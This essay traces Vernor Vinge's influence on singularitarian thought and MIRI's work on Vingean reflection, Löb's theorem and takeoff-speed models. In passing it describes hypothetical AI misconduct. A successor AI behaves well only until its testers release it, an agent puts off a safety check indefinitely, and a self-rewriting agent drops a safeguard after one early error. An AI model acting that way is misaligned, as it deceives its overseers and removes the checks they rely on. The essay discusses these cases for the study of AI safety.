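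Finney replied that computers had so far supplied too little of the world's total thinking power to matter, but might supply most of it within a few decades. Hanson answered that total thinking power would then double about every two years, which might still be too slow for Vinge's scenario. That is growth of 41 percent a year, while the world economy usually grows about 3 percent. Hanson questioned whether the change could happen within weeks, but even on his figures it would be far larger than the Industrial Revolution if thinking power was what mattered.

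Hanson also asked Yudkowsky to defend the argument in which computers design faster computers and each doubling takes half as long as the last. He wrote that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling times of computer hardware, and that nobody would expect twice as many chip researchers to halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that the calculation was only an illustration, and that his confidence came from what he thought he could do himself. Given a computer as powerful as a brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he expected to produce an AI with superhuman technological ability within five years. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. This gave Hanson nothing to examine except Yudkowsky's opinion of his own ability.

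### Vinge's ranking

On 15 September Vinge ranked the possibilities from most to least likely, while remarking that it was foolish to bet:

1. A very hard takeoff, in a mind spread across many small networked processors.
2. No singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software.
3. Computers that amplify human intelligence, tied with "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines gradually become a single superorganism.

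The second possibility, which Vinge called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" in his replies to the commentators, is that the best software anyone can write improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If hardware goes from a thousand units of power to a million, the software becomes twice as effective, and doubling its effectiveness again takes a trillion units. Vinge didn't claim that the rule was true, but he said he was exploring that kind of future in his Slow Zone stories, where technology levels off after a few hundred years and people remember our time as the "era of failed dreams". *A Deepness in the Sky*, which came out the following year, therefore shows something close to what he considered the second most likely future.

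He also suggested how to tell which future was coming. He would bet on Murphy if programmers kept building large systems by deterministic rules, and on the singularity if they turned to unpredictable methods that resembled biology. In the second case, he wrote, the most powerful systems in ten or fifteen years might best be described "in animal (or at least biological) terms". This was a good forecast, as deep learning began to overtake older methods about fourteen years later, and developers now train their most capable systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line.

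Hanson also complained that many of Vinge's fans used the word "unknowable" to stop others from analysing the future at all, and he asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge answered that he enjoyed such speculation himself and had created the Zones partly as a place to do it. He added that if the takeoff turned out to be soft, thinking about superhuman minds in advance would be a matter of life and death.

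Vinge then reduced his position to saying that superhuman intelligence is plausible if progress continues for a few more years, and that progress after that will be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." He concluded that Vinge meant only that superhumans would bring big changes, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how soon and how fast. This conclusion is fair about the speed, because Vinge never offered a worked-out mechanism for it, but less fair about the rest, since Vinge had just ranked the scenarios and named a sign that would help to tell them apart.

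Yudkowsky had a different objection. He had already told Hanson that Vinge's version was too abstract to debate until somebody added a specific model (quoted in Hanson 1998). In another message in the same thread, he wrote that Vinge had not invented the singularity but was "the person who noticed it". He wanted to discuss "*Earth's* Singularity", about which Vinge had no special authority.

### "The rest of my life"

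On the second day of the discussion, Yudkowsky explained how he came to the subject. As a child he owned *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a popular book about transhumanist science, and he dreamed of living as an upload inside his favourite science fiction worlds. Then he borrowed Vinge's story collection *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library. On page 47 he read that superhuman intelligence would bring history to "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

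In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalls that his first thought was that Vinge was right, and his second was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." His first essay on the singularity followed within months, though by 1998 he considered large parts of it wrong.

This is the clearest case of influence in the archives. He wrote about it only a few years after the event, named the page, and went on to spend his career on the subject. But the sentence that affected him comes from Vinge's note on "Bookworm, Run!", the same note that describes Campbell's rejection letter, and not from the fiction. He also already wanted to be uploaded when he read the book, so it redirected his interest in the future rather than creating it.

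In the same post Yudkowsky described a more recent change of mind. He had once been sure that the Powers would be ethical and that he would therefore survive and become a Power himself. He was still sure they would be ethical, but now thought they might end up "taking us apart for spare atoms" anyway, since efficiency might require it. He still meant to work for the singularity, and wrote that his dedication hardly depended on whether the chance of a bad outcome was 0 or 90 percent.

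In his comment for Hanson, Yudkowsky explained that he believed moral questions have true answers and that a more intelligent mind is better at finding them. If the Powers killed everyone, he thought, they would have reasons that their victims would accept if the victims were intelligent enough. Bostrom disagreed in the same set of comments. He saw no reason why a mind should take up a worthy goal merely because it was intelligent, and thought a superintelligence could devote itself to turning the universe into park benches. A similar example with paper clips, which he published five years later, became famous. Yudkowsky eventually came to agree with Bostrom and spent most of his career working on the danger.

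Yudkowsky argued in a comment that the singularity was both good and inevitable. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with the comment and took that as a reason to be careful. He observed that many successful ideologies have claimed to be both good and inevitable, whether or not the claims were true.

In the same comment, Yudkowsky also warned against giving a machine a fixed goal such as serving humans, because it might change what it means by "serve" or "humans". He credited the idea to Egan and Isaac Asimov but didn't name the books. In Egan's *Quarantine* (1992), people with a brain implant that makes them loyal to an organisation reason that only the perfectly loyal can say what the organisation really is, which frees them from its orders. Asimov wrote about robots who conclude that they are the human beings they have to obey. These stories illustrate the problem clearly, but they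 don't support the solution Yudkowsky proposed at the time, which was to give the machine no goal and let it work out the right one.

### Novels as names for scenarios

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky listed sixteen reasons why superhuman minds might leave people alone or never appear, which he called "Zone Barriers" after Vinge's novel. He labelled most of them with a work of fiction and rated how likely they were:

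| Reason | Story | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The new minds leave for a better universe | *Marooned in Realtime* | Moderate probability |
| They set aside a quintillionth of their capacity for the species that made them | *Permutation City* | Low probability |
| They prefer to live near neutron stars and black holes | Brin's *Heaven's Reach* | Slightly plausible |
| All of humanity becomes superhuman in step | Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" | Very slightly plausible |
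| Whoever masters nanotechnology first stops everyone else's progress | Walter Jon Williams's *Aristoi* | Very slightly plausible |
| Powers can think only at the edge of the galaxy | *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Not plausible |

Yudkowsky admired Vinge's audacity in inventing the Zones, but did not see how anything like them could exist outside science fiction. Evidently he could love a novel and borrow its words without accepting its premises. He used titles in place of long descriptions of each future, which only works among people who have read the same books.

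The labels also left out much of what was in the novels. When Yudkowsky writes that people might "stick around in Permutation City until we grow up", he means a comfortable home for uploads, but in the novel the city falls apart. The ratings are also guesses. He gave reasons for some, but he didn't base the distinction between "slightly plausible" and "very slightly plausible" on any calculation.

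He also suggested that the Zones might exist because a vast mind at the centre of the galaxy uses up some ingredient that all thought requires, so nobody else can think there. He called the ingredient "eganite", presumably after Egan. Vinge had already mentioned the Zones, in his reply to Nielsen, as an example of an intelligence that people might mistake for a force of nature.

### Borrowed words

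"Powers" was the most useful word that singularitarians took from Vinge. In his novels, physics confines Powers to the edge of the galaxy, but Yudkowsky's essays use the word for any superintelligence, including one that somebody might soon build on Earth. Yudkowsky also named his personal website "The Low Beyond", after the part of the Beyond just above the Slow Zone, presumably as a joke about how far humanity had come.

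Shock levels owe less to the novels. Yudkowsky published the scale in 1999, adapting the term "future shock", which the writer Alvin Toffler had made popular. It runs from level 0, for people comfortable with the technology around them, to level 4, for people who can calmly discuss the singularity and Powers. Yudkowsky put the average science fiction fan at level 2 and Extropians at level 3, so by naming his own list SL4 he was asking for readers who had gone well beyond ordinary science fiction. The Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, recommended the scale as a tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate spreading of ideas, and noted that careful wording could make level 4 ideas easier for newcomers to accept.

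People soon began to use the levels to measure enthusiasm. In a message from about October 2000, Yudkowsky protested that a level was supposed to measure what no longer shocked a person, not what fascinated them. By that standard he put New Age believers at about minus 3, because pyramids still impressed them.

Others used the levels to describe which technologies a person believes will arrive. The LessWrong post *Shock Levels Are Point Estimates* criticises the scale for reducing such beliefs to a single level. One commenter's figures correspond to four technologies that each have an independent 20 percent chance of arriving. The chance that none arrives is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, and the chance that exactly one arrives is also 41 percent. Somebody with these beliefs doesn't belong on any single level. The chances are probably not independent, though, because a superintelligence could quickly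 develop the other technologies. Another commenter rightly thought the post was about something other than Yudkowsky's original scale, since a person can listen calmly to an idea without believing it.

Yudkowsky borrowed "godshatter", the novel's word for the fragments of a dying Power in Pham Nuwen's brain, to describe human desires in his November 2007 essay "Thou Art Godshatter". Natural selection favours only the spread of genes, but it could not make early humans want to spread their genes, since they knew nothing about them. It instead produced many separate desires, including those for sugar, sex, friendship and play. People now pursue these for their own sake, and use contraception to enjoy sex without having children. Yudkowsky concluded that human values are too varied to sum up in one simple principle, so nobody should expect to write them into an AI in a sentence.

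The word only partly fits the essay. Pham's fragments still serve Old One's purpose and help to destroy the Blight, whereas the essay depends on human desires having become independent of the process that produced them. Its argument about evolution would be just as strong with a different word.

### From evidence to warning

In March 2000 the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* printed a letter in which Yudkowsky corrected its definition of the singularity. Yudkowsky (2001) later reposted it to the Extropians. He wrote that *A Fire Upon the Deep* "shows in the opening pages" that minds with enhanced intelligence are better at enhancing intelligence. But a novel can't show this, because Vinge made the Blight grow quickly to serve the plot, and much of that growth came from the archive's recipes.

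Two years later, Yudkowsky (2002) made better use of *Permutation City* in *Singularity Fun Theory*, where he used it to pose a problem and not to settle one. In the novel, Peer gives himself a passion for carving table legs and makes them by the hundred thousand, which raises the question of whether immortal minds would have to alter themselves like this to avoid boredom. Yudkowsky looked for an alternative. He argued that a person who has learned to solve the Rubik's Cube gets little more from it, but can move on to harder puzzles. He suggested that the supply of new problems grows faster than the intelligence needed to solve them, so a mind that kept growing would never run out. His only evidence was that humans have more interesting problems than apes do, and he admitted he had no mathematical version of the claim. He later replaced the page with a series of essays on LessWrong.

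In October 2007 he published "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", a warning against using fiction as evidence. He complained that people begin discussions of AI with *The Matrix* or *The Terminator*, as if these films were cases to learn from. His own letter of 2000 is a good example of the fallacy. An author doesn't choose events by how likely they are. A story also needs many vivid details, and each one makes the whole less probable. If a plot depends on ten events and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole plot is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Yet readers who remember the plot clearly may find it more believable than a vague forecast.

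Dale Carrico, a persistent critic of transhumanism, noted the change in *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (Carrico, 2008), quoting a friend who said that singularitarians had taken the opposite view of science fiction ten years earlier. The friend suspected that they had changed their view because they resented the leading writers for not taking them seriously. Carrico added that futurists compete with novelists for the same readers and often write science fiction without the characters or plot. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that his essay had considered the usual defence of fiction, that it helps people visualise possibilities.

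The friend was right that Yudkowsky had changed his practice. Nobody in the exchange produced evidence that resentment was the motive, and resentment wouldn't make the argument wrong anyway. The warning is still compatible with what Yudkowsky had done with Peer's table legs, because a single story can reveal a gap in a general claim, even if it can't show how often the gap matters.

### Recommendations

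LessWrong's reading lists give less evidence of how members used the novels. *Recommended reading for new rationalists* asked members to suggest one book, section or essay per comment so that votes could rank them. The organiser expected some overlap with the Singularity Institute's list but wanted a separate one because the two had different purposes. In *Book Recommendations*, one member lists books that can change how a person sees the world, including Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which is nonfiction.

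Members sometimes recommend Vinge for reasons other than superintelligence. Halberstadt (2024), in *Sci-Fi books micro-reviews*, gives *A Deepness in the Sky* ten out of ten and *A Fire Upon the Deep* nine. He praises the first for its aliens, its treatment of translation and a spacefaring civilisation that uses no technology known to be impossible.

Other recent readers do connect the books with AI. *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the Emergents' difficulties with their Focused workers "inadvertently relevant" to language models. *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* (2026), the essay that compares the Focused with language models, simply calls the Blight a dangerous "ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Readers now apply AI safety terms like this one to Vinge's villain, whereas singularitarians in the 1990s took their terms for future AI from Vinge.

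### Ideas that went back to the novelists

The communities also gave novelists ideas. Robert Bradbury, a regular on the Extropians list, came up with the Matrioshka brain that appears in *Accelerando*. Stross read the list and used the same name for the design, which is good evidence that he borrowed it.

The evidence that the list influenced MacLeod is less direct. Hanson recognised people like the list's members in the Outwarders of *The Cassini Division*. But Moravec and others had described similar plans in popular books, so MacLeod could have written the novel without reading the list.

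Brin was already writing a sequel to Asimov's *Foundation* novels when he was asked to comment on Vinge for the 1998 debate. He said the book would suggest that conservative robots might hold back a human singularity for thousands of years because they feared it would do harm. He therefore probably did not get the idea from the debate.

Vinge is the only one of these novelists to describe in the debate how his outlook had changed. He had been "brought up short" a few years earlier, partly by Egan's stories about quantum mechanics, which depicted kinds of progress that did not fit Vinge's earlier ideas. He realised that his optimism about the future "might be homey and conservative".

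## Vingean reflection: from a novelist's difficulty to a research problem

Vinge gave up a story because he could not script a character much cleverer than himself. An author who knew every move such a character would make could make the same moves, and so would be just as clever. The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, applied this problem to machines by asking how an AI can decide whether to build a smarter AI if it can't work out what the smarter one will do.

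### Predicting the result but not the moves

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses chess to explain the difficulty. Anyone who knew exactly where IBM's Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they can't have known its moves in advance. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they could tell that it would play to win and would beat nearly anyone.

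Suppose an amateur can guess each of a program's moves with 60 percent probability. The chance of guessing all 40 of its moves in a game is 0.6⁴⁰, or about one in 750 million, yet the amateur can be almost certain of losing. Against a stronger program, the amateur guesses less accurately but can be more certain of losing. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty.

A reader of the Arbital page objected that people could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. As with Egan's large notebook, this would take far too long to help anyone during a game.

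Confidence in the result also has limits. Deep Blue lost its 1996 match against Garry Kasparov, the world champion, 4–2, and won the 1997 rematch by only 3½–2½. More importantly, its programmers knew its goal because they had chosen it. Someone who knew only that a machine was superintelligent could not predict what kind of world it would create. Under Vingean uncertainty, people can therefore see past Vinge's "wall" only when they know the machine's goals.

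An AI that designs a better AI is in the same position as Deep Blue's programmers. It has to approve the design without knowing what its successor will observe, think or do, so it needs a general argument that covers every case. Yudkowsky and his colleagues call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection.

In a paper introduced by MIRI's *New report* (2015), MIRI researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that the standard theory of rational choice leaves the problem out. An ideal agent in that theory can plan by backward induction, finding the best final action for every possible situation, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present. Ten decisions, each with only two actions and two possible observations, already produce about a million histories to consider. An agent that could do this for its successor would know all the successor's choices in advance, so the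 successor could not be smarter.

Fallenstein and Soares doubted that testing the successor would be enough. A machine smarter than its testers might behave well only until they released it, and no laboratory can reproduce every situation it might face. So the two researchers studied agents that rely on mathematical proof.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

A year earlier, *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) had described such an agent in detail. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever program that nobody fully trusts, the suggester, proposes a different action along with a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. A simple program, the verifier, checks the proof line by line. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default if it isn't.

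A person can easily see why this is safe. If everything the agent can prove is true, it never does worse than the default. Now suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a faster one of the same design. The agent has to prove that the replacement is safe too, and the natural way is to repeat the person's argument:

1. The successor will take either the default action or one that it has proved to be at least as good.
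2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So the successor will never do worse than the default.

The agent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code, without knowing which actions the successor will take. Line 2 is a problem if the successor uses the same axioms and rules of proof as the agent, because it then means that the agent's own proofs are always right, which the agent cannot prove.

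### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published the relevant theorem in 1955. Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Then for any statement S:

**If T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S.**

So T can guarantee that a proof of S would be correct only if T already proves S. For example, let S be "0 = 1". The guarantee "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T never proves 0 = 1, which is the same as saying that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this guarantee, it also proves 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

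The usual proof of Löb's theorem uses a statement that refers to itself. Let L be the statement "if T proves L, then S", and suppose that T proves "if T proves S, then S".

1. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that arithmetic can describe.
2. L and "T proves L" together imply S. So if T proves L, then T proves S, and T is strong enough to prove this fact.
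3. Combining this with the supposition, T proves "if T proves L, then S".
4. But that statement is L, so T proves L.
5. T therefore proves that it proves L, and by step 3 it proves S.

Löb's theorem can also be useful. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) applies a version of it to programs that can read each other's code. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they find a proof that both will cooperate. From their code, one can prove that if such a proof exists, both will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof that both cooperate, so they do, instead of waiting for each other forever.

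For the agent choosing a successor, S is the statement "this action is at least as good as the default". If the agent accepted line 2 for every action, it could prove S for every action, even the worst. Without line 2, it can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

They also described a partial workaround, in which each successor uses a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory. T₁ is T₀ with added axioms saying that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same guarantee about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove line 2 about a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. The seventh successor uses T₀ and cannot approve another this way.

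Even T₀ is strong enough for nearly all of mathematics, so later generations lose little besides the ability to approve successors. A designer could also start with a number so high that the chain would outlast any real machine. But no agent in the chain could trust an equal, and Fallenstein and Soares did not find this solution satisfactory.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also trust its successors too much. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice a moment later with the same code. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed either way, so it can wait. The later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

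An agent that uses ordinary set theory avoids this mistake because of the Löbian obstacle. It can't prove that its later self's reasoning is sound, so it presses the button now. A good solution therefore has to let an agent trust its successors without letting it leave the work to them forever.

### Ways round the obstacle

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of proof systems in which each one can prove that the next is reliable, so the agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. The guarantee covers only claims that a computer could check up to any given time, such as "the AI does not destroy the world in its first *n* steps". Many safety requirements have this form, but a promise that the button will eventually be pressed does not, because no finite wait can show that it is false.

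*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a report on a MIRI summer workshop, says that some designs could already avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. The participants thought of further tests that most of these designs failed. In one, an agent proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook because its memory is full. A week later, it finds the note and can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true. In another, an agent with a strict safety rule examines its own code, can't prove that it will stay safe, and decides to destroy itself.

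The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested letting an agent act on a statement when it has proved only that the statement is provable. This solves the notebook problem but not the original obstacle. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) also suggests letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. For an AI that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some of its code off limits. The restriction makes a successor easier to trust but removes much of the reason for building one.

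Another approach is to change the rules of logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and presents two alternatives that avoid Löb's theorem. These alternatives give an agent a consistent way to describe its own beliefs, but the agent would still need a way to judge a particular successor.

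The AI researcher Paul Christiano tried replacing certainty with probability, which *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents as a fundamentally new approach. But Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox came back in almost the same form.

### Trust without proof

By late 2024 Abram Demski, who had worked on the problem at MIRI, knew of nobody else from the earlier efforts still working on it. He wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that he had "lost interest in the Löbian approach" and preferred to study agents that weigh probabilities and benefits. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

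*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that one agent trusts another if it would not want to alter the other when given the chance. This definition doesn't mention proof. The easiest case is an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. It can't gain anything by rewriting itself that it couldn't also gain by choosing different responses at the start, provided the world rewards what it does and not how it is built. But such an agent doesn't face Vinge's difficulty, because it plans all its moves in advance.

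A more realistic agent decides as it goes along, and may have a good reason to rewrite itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other press is green with probability *p*, it expects 10*p* dollars from pressing green and 5(1 − *p*) dollars from pressing red. It will press red whenever *p* is below one third, so it may end up with $5 instead of $10. An agent that foresaw this would want to rewrite itself to press green.

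Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind has no reason to rewrite itself if it never faces such coordination failures. They also assume that each rewrite changes only one response, and that the agent can judge how good its best future choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates Vinge's principle.

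An unsigned draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken this assumption by allowing errors in the agent's estimates. If the relevant error is at most ε, rewriting the code can look better than leaving it alone by at most ε. The draft argues that the average error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. A shrinking average is weak protection for a safeguard, because the agent could permanently remove the safeguard through a single early mistake.

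### Systems that learn by training

The obvious criticism of the proof-based work is that developers train modern AI systems and judge them by tests. MIRI conceded in 2015 that real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but defended proof as the best formal model available for reasoning about an agent without predicting its actions in detail.

A commenter on Demski's post suggested focusing on systems whose learning method stays fixed while their abilities grow, which describes much of current deep learning. Demski answered that if people don't understand the algorithm that training produces, they can't rule out that parts of it have their own views about self-improvement.

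Testing also leaves the problem of trust unsolved. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, and Fallenstein and Soares show that it runs into the Löbian obstacle. Researchers at Cambridge have since built a "Red Queen Gödel Machine" that improves through evaluation. According to *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026), a fixed test becomes "a ceiling" for a self-improving agent, so the researchers let the agent and its evaluator develop together. This may let the agent improve further, but somebody still has to judge whether each new evaluator is better than the last.

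The procrastination paradox can also arise without formal proof. A trained agent could put off a safety check because it expected a more capable version to do it, and that version could do the same. People face a similar problem when they use one AI model to help build or check the next, since they can't review every decision it makes.

Proof has meanwhile become more practical, because language models can write formal proofs and small programs can check them. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a design much like the suggester and verifier. A language model, a person or a search program proposes a change to a system, and a trusted checker accepts it only with suitable evidence. In one example, the change makes a programming language treat a number in front of other numbers as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The checker accepts this change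 because everything that worked before still gives the same result, but it rejects one that would double every numerical answer.

A related program, *climber*, reverses the direction of the chain from T₇ to T₀. Its logic gets stronger with each change, and an outside checker certifies every addition. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because the guarantee comes from outside the system, and people have to trust the checker. In Amin's design the checker can change too, but only if another checker one level up approves. The method also needs an exact statement to prove. Programmers can write one for a programming language, but nobody knows how to write one for a requirement such as "never deceive your users".

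### The debt to Vinge

Fallenstein and Soares chose the term "Vingean reflection" in honour of Vinge's 1993 essay, not one of his novels. Yudkowsky had been working on the singularity since he first read Vinge, so Vinge's influence on how MIRI framed the problem is easy to trace. The mathematics came from Löb's theorem, which answered a question from the logician Leon Henkin eleven years before Vinge sold "Bookworm, Run!". Anyone who asked whether a Gödel machine could approve its own replacement would have run into the same theorem. Amin reached similar questions through research on programming languages and cites neither Vinge nor MIRI.

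MIRI's researchers turned Vinge's difficulty into a requirement for their own theories. An argument for trusting a successor has to work without predicting the successor's specific actions.

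## Self-improvement, alien minds and succession compared

MIRI's researchers asked how a machine could trust a smarter successor, while the novelists were more interested in what the successor would do to everyone else. The novelists disagree about how such minds would improve, whether people could understand them and what would happen to humanity.

| Work | What drives improvement | Can people understand the greater minds? | What happens to people |
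|---|---|---|---|
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Recipes from an ancient archive | No | The Blight kills or controls them; most Powers leave them alone |
| *Accelerando* | Computing power and competition between companies | Not without giving up a human mind | Posthumans outcompete them and take the planets |
| *Permutation City* | Copying, and evolution in the Autoverse | Yes | Some live on as Copies |
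| *Diaspora* | Speed, and cautious tests of new kinds of mind | Yes, with enough time | The polises leave them alone |
| *Blindsight* | Natural selection, without selves | Their tactics, but they may have no experiences to share | Vampires seem to be replacing them |
| The Hyperion novels | Evolution of parasitic programs | Partly | The Core uses their brains |
| *The Quantum Thief* and its sequels | Copying of human minds | Mostly, since the minds began as human | The Founders copy and enslave them |

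### How fast minds improve

One equation can represent most of these stories:

dI/dt = kI^p

Here I is capability, t is time and k sets the overall pace. The exponent p measures how much a gain in capability speeds up the next gain. Suppose capability starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year, so growth begins at the same rate in every case.

- If p = ½, capability after t years is (1 + t/4)². The first doubling takes 1.7 years, the second 2.3 and the third 3.3, and a thousandfold gain takes about 122 years. Any p below 1 has this pattern, in which growth never stops but each doubling takes longer than the last.
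- If p = 1, growth is exponential. Every doubling takes 1.4 years, and a thousandfold gain takes about 14 years.
- If p = 2, capability is 1/(1 − t/2). The first doubling takes a year, the next six months and the one after that three months. Capability becomes infinite at time 1/(k × starting I), which is two years, and it passes a thousand less than a day before that.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so in the last case some limit that the equation leaves out must eventually slow the growth. The argument about processors that design faster processors is an example of p = 2, because each doubling in speed takes half as long as the one before.

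In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates how fast a machine's intelligence, I, grows by dividing the design effort that goes into the machine by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve further. If the growth rate is proportional to I^p, then p is 1 when effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, as Thorstad (2024) explains in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Bostrom makes p equal to 2 by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. If growth followed p = 2 exactly and became infinite at 18 months, intelligence would take nine months to double. His figures fit dI/dt = kI(1 + I), in which people keep contributing a constant effort alongside the machine.

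The Blight comes closest to p = 2. The network in the archive takes about a year to pass the human level, but within days the Blight experiences each hour as longer than all the time before it. That requires at least one doubling an hour, far faster than anything in the first year, so its proportional growth rate must have risen. Once the Blight regains its old powers, though, it shows no sign of developing further.

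Growth in *Accelerando* is mostly exponential (p = 1), since its machines' computing power doubles at a steady rate through the 2030s. Computing power may not track what the machines can do, though, and the mass of the planets limits how far it can grow. Copying minds also gives p = 1 if each copy can produce the resources for another within a fixed time. The Sobornost can grow this way, but each of a billion copies of Matjek Chen is no cleverer than the first.

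In *Permutation City*, computing gets scarcer and more expensive, which keeps p below 1. In *Diaspora*, Konishi tests about a thousand new instructions every thirty years no matter how much it has already learned, so its p is close to 0. If the novel's citizens used their speed to design faster hardware, p could approach 2, but none of them wants to.

Evolution also has a p near 0, because useful mutations don't arrive faster in smarter animals. The scramblers would have needed a very long time to become formidable this way. The Core began with evolution and later turned to design, yet three centuries after leaving human control it still hasn't finished its Ultimate Intelligence. So of these writers, only Vinge depicts something like an intelligence explosion, and he gave it a finished design to follow.

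### Objections to fast growth

The philosopher Thorstad, writing in *Philosophical Studies*, doubts that a p of 1 or more could last while intelligence grew a thousandfold. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often slows down. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve much like the p = 2 case to the world's population. The curve became infinite on 13 November 2026, when the actual population was a little over eight billion.

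His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chip makers kept up Moore's law between 1971 and 2014 by spending far more on research as it became eighteen times less productive. This undermines Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance, which treats Moore's law as the product of roughly constant effort.

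The third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process runs only ten times faster. The fourth reason is that physical limits will block some routes to improvement. Transistors are already about ten atoms wide, and too much power overheats a chip.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains.

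This last argument depends heavily on the units. In chess, gaining 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a player whose rating rises steadily has odds that improve exponentially. Nobody has a scale of general intelligence that would settle which measure to use, so it is hard for either side to say what p is.

Readers debated the other objections in the comments on Harris's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. One cited work by the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who found that growth can keep accelerating even when ideas become much harder to find. People can't quickly turn extra wealth into more human researchers. If AI can do the research, they can use that wealth to add AI workers, who produce more wealth, and the workforce may grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas. A defender of the paper replied that this argument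 concerns the economy, not intelligence, and that Thorstad never treated diminishing returns as decisive on their own. Another reader added that AI could do most useful work without being able to overpower people.

One commenter replied that intelligent search finds ways around bottlenecks. A company that runs short of data, for example, can use computing power to generate more, or look for algorithms that need less. That works when one input can replace another, but not when a factory takes three years to build. Even Thorstad's example still allows a tenfold speed-up, enough to fit a decade of research into a year.

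### AI research in 2026

Thorstad wrote when AI did little of the work of improving AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described the company delegating more of that work to its models, though full self-improvement had not arrived. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code added to the company's software, and that engineers shipped about eight times as much code as before 2025.

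Researchers who produce eight times as much code don't necessarily get eight times as much research done. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on coding and that the other half of their work had not sped up. In a standard economic model, their output then rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. AI may also write longer code for the same job, and allowing for that could lower the figure to about 2. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5. Progress also requires computing power for experiments, so under a formula he quotes, 2.8 times the labour makes research only about 1.8 times as fast.

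METR staff then spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. METR estimates that the company is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figure as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

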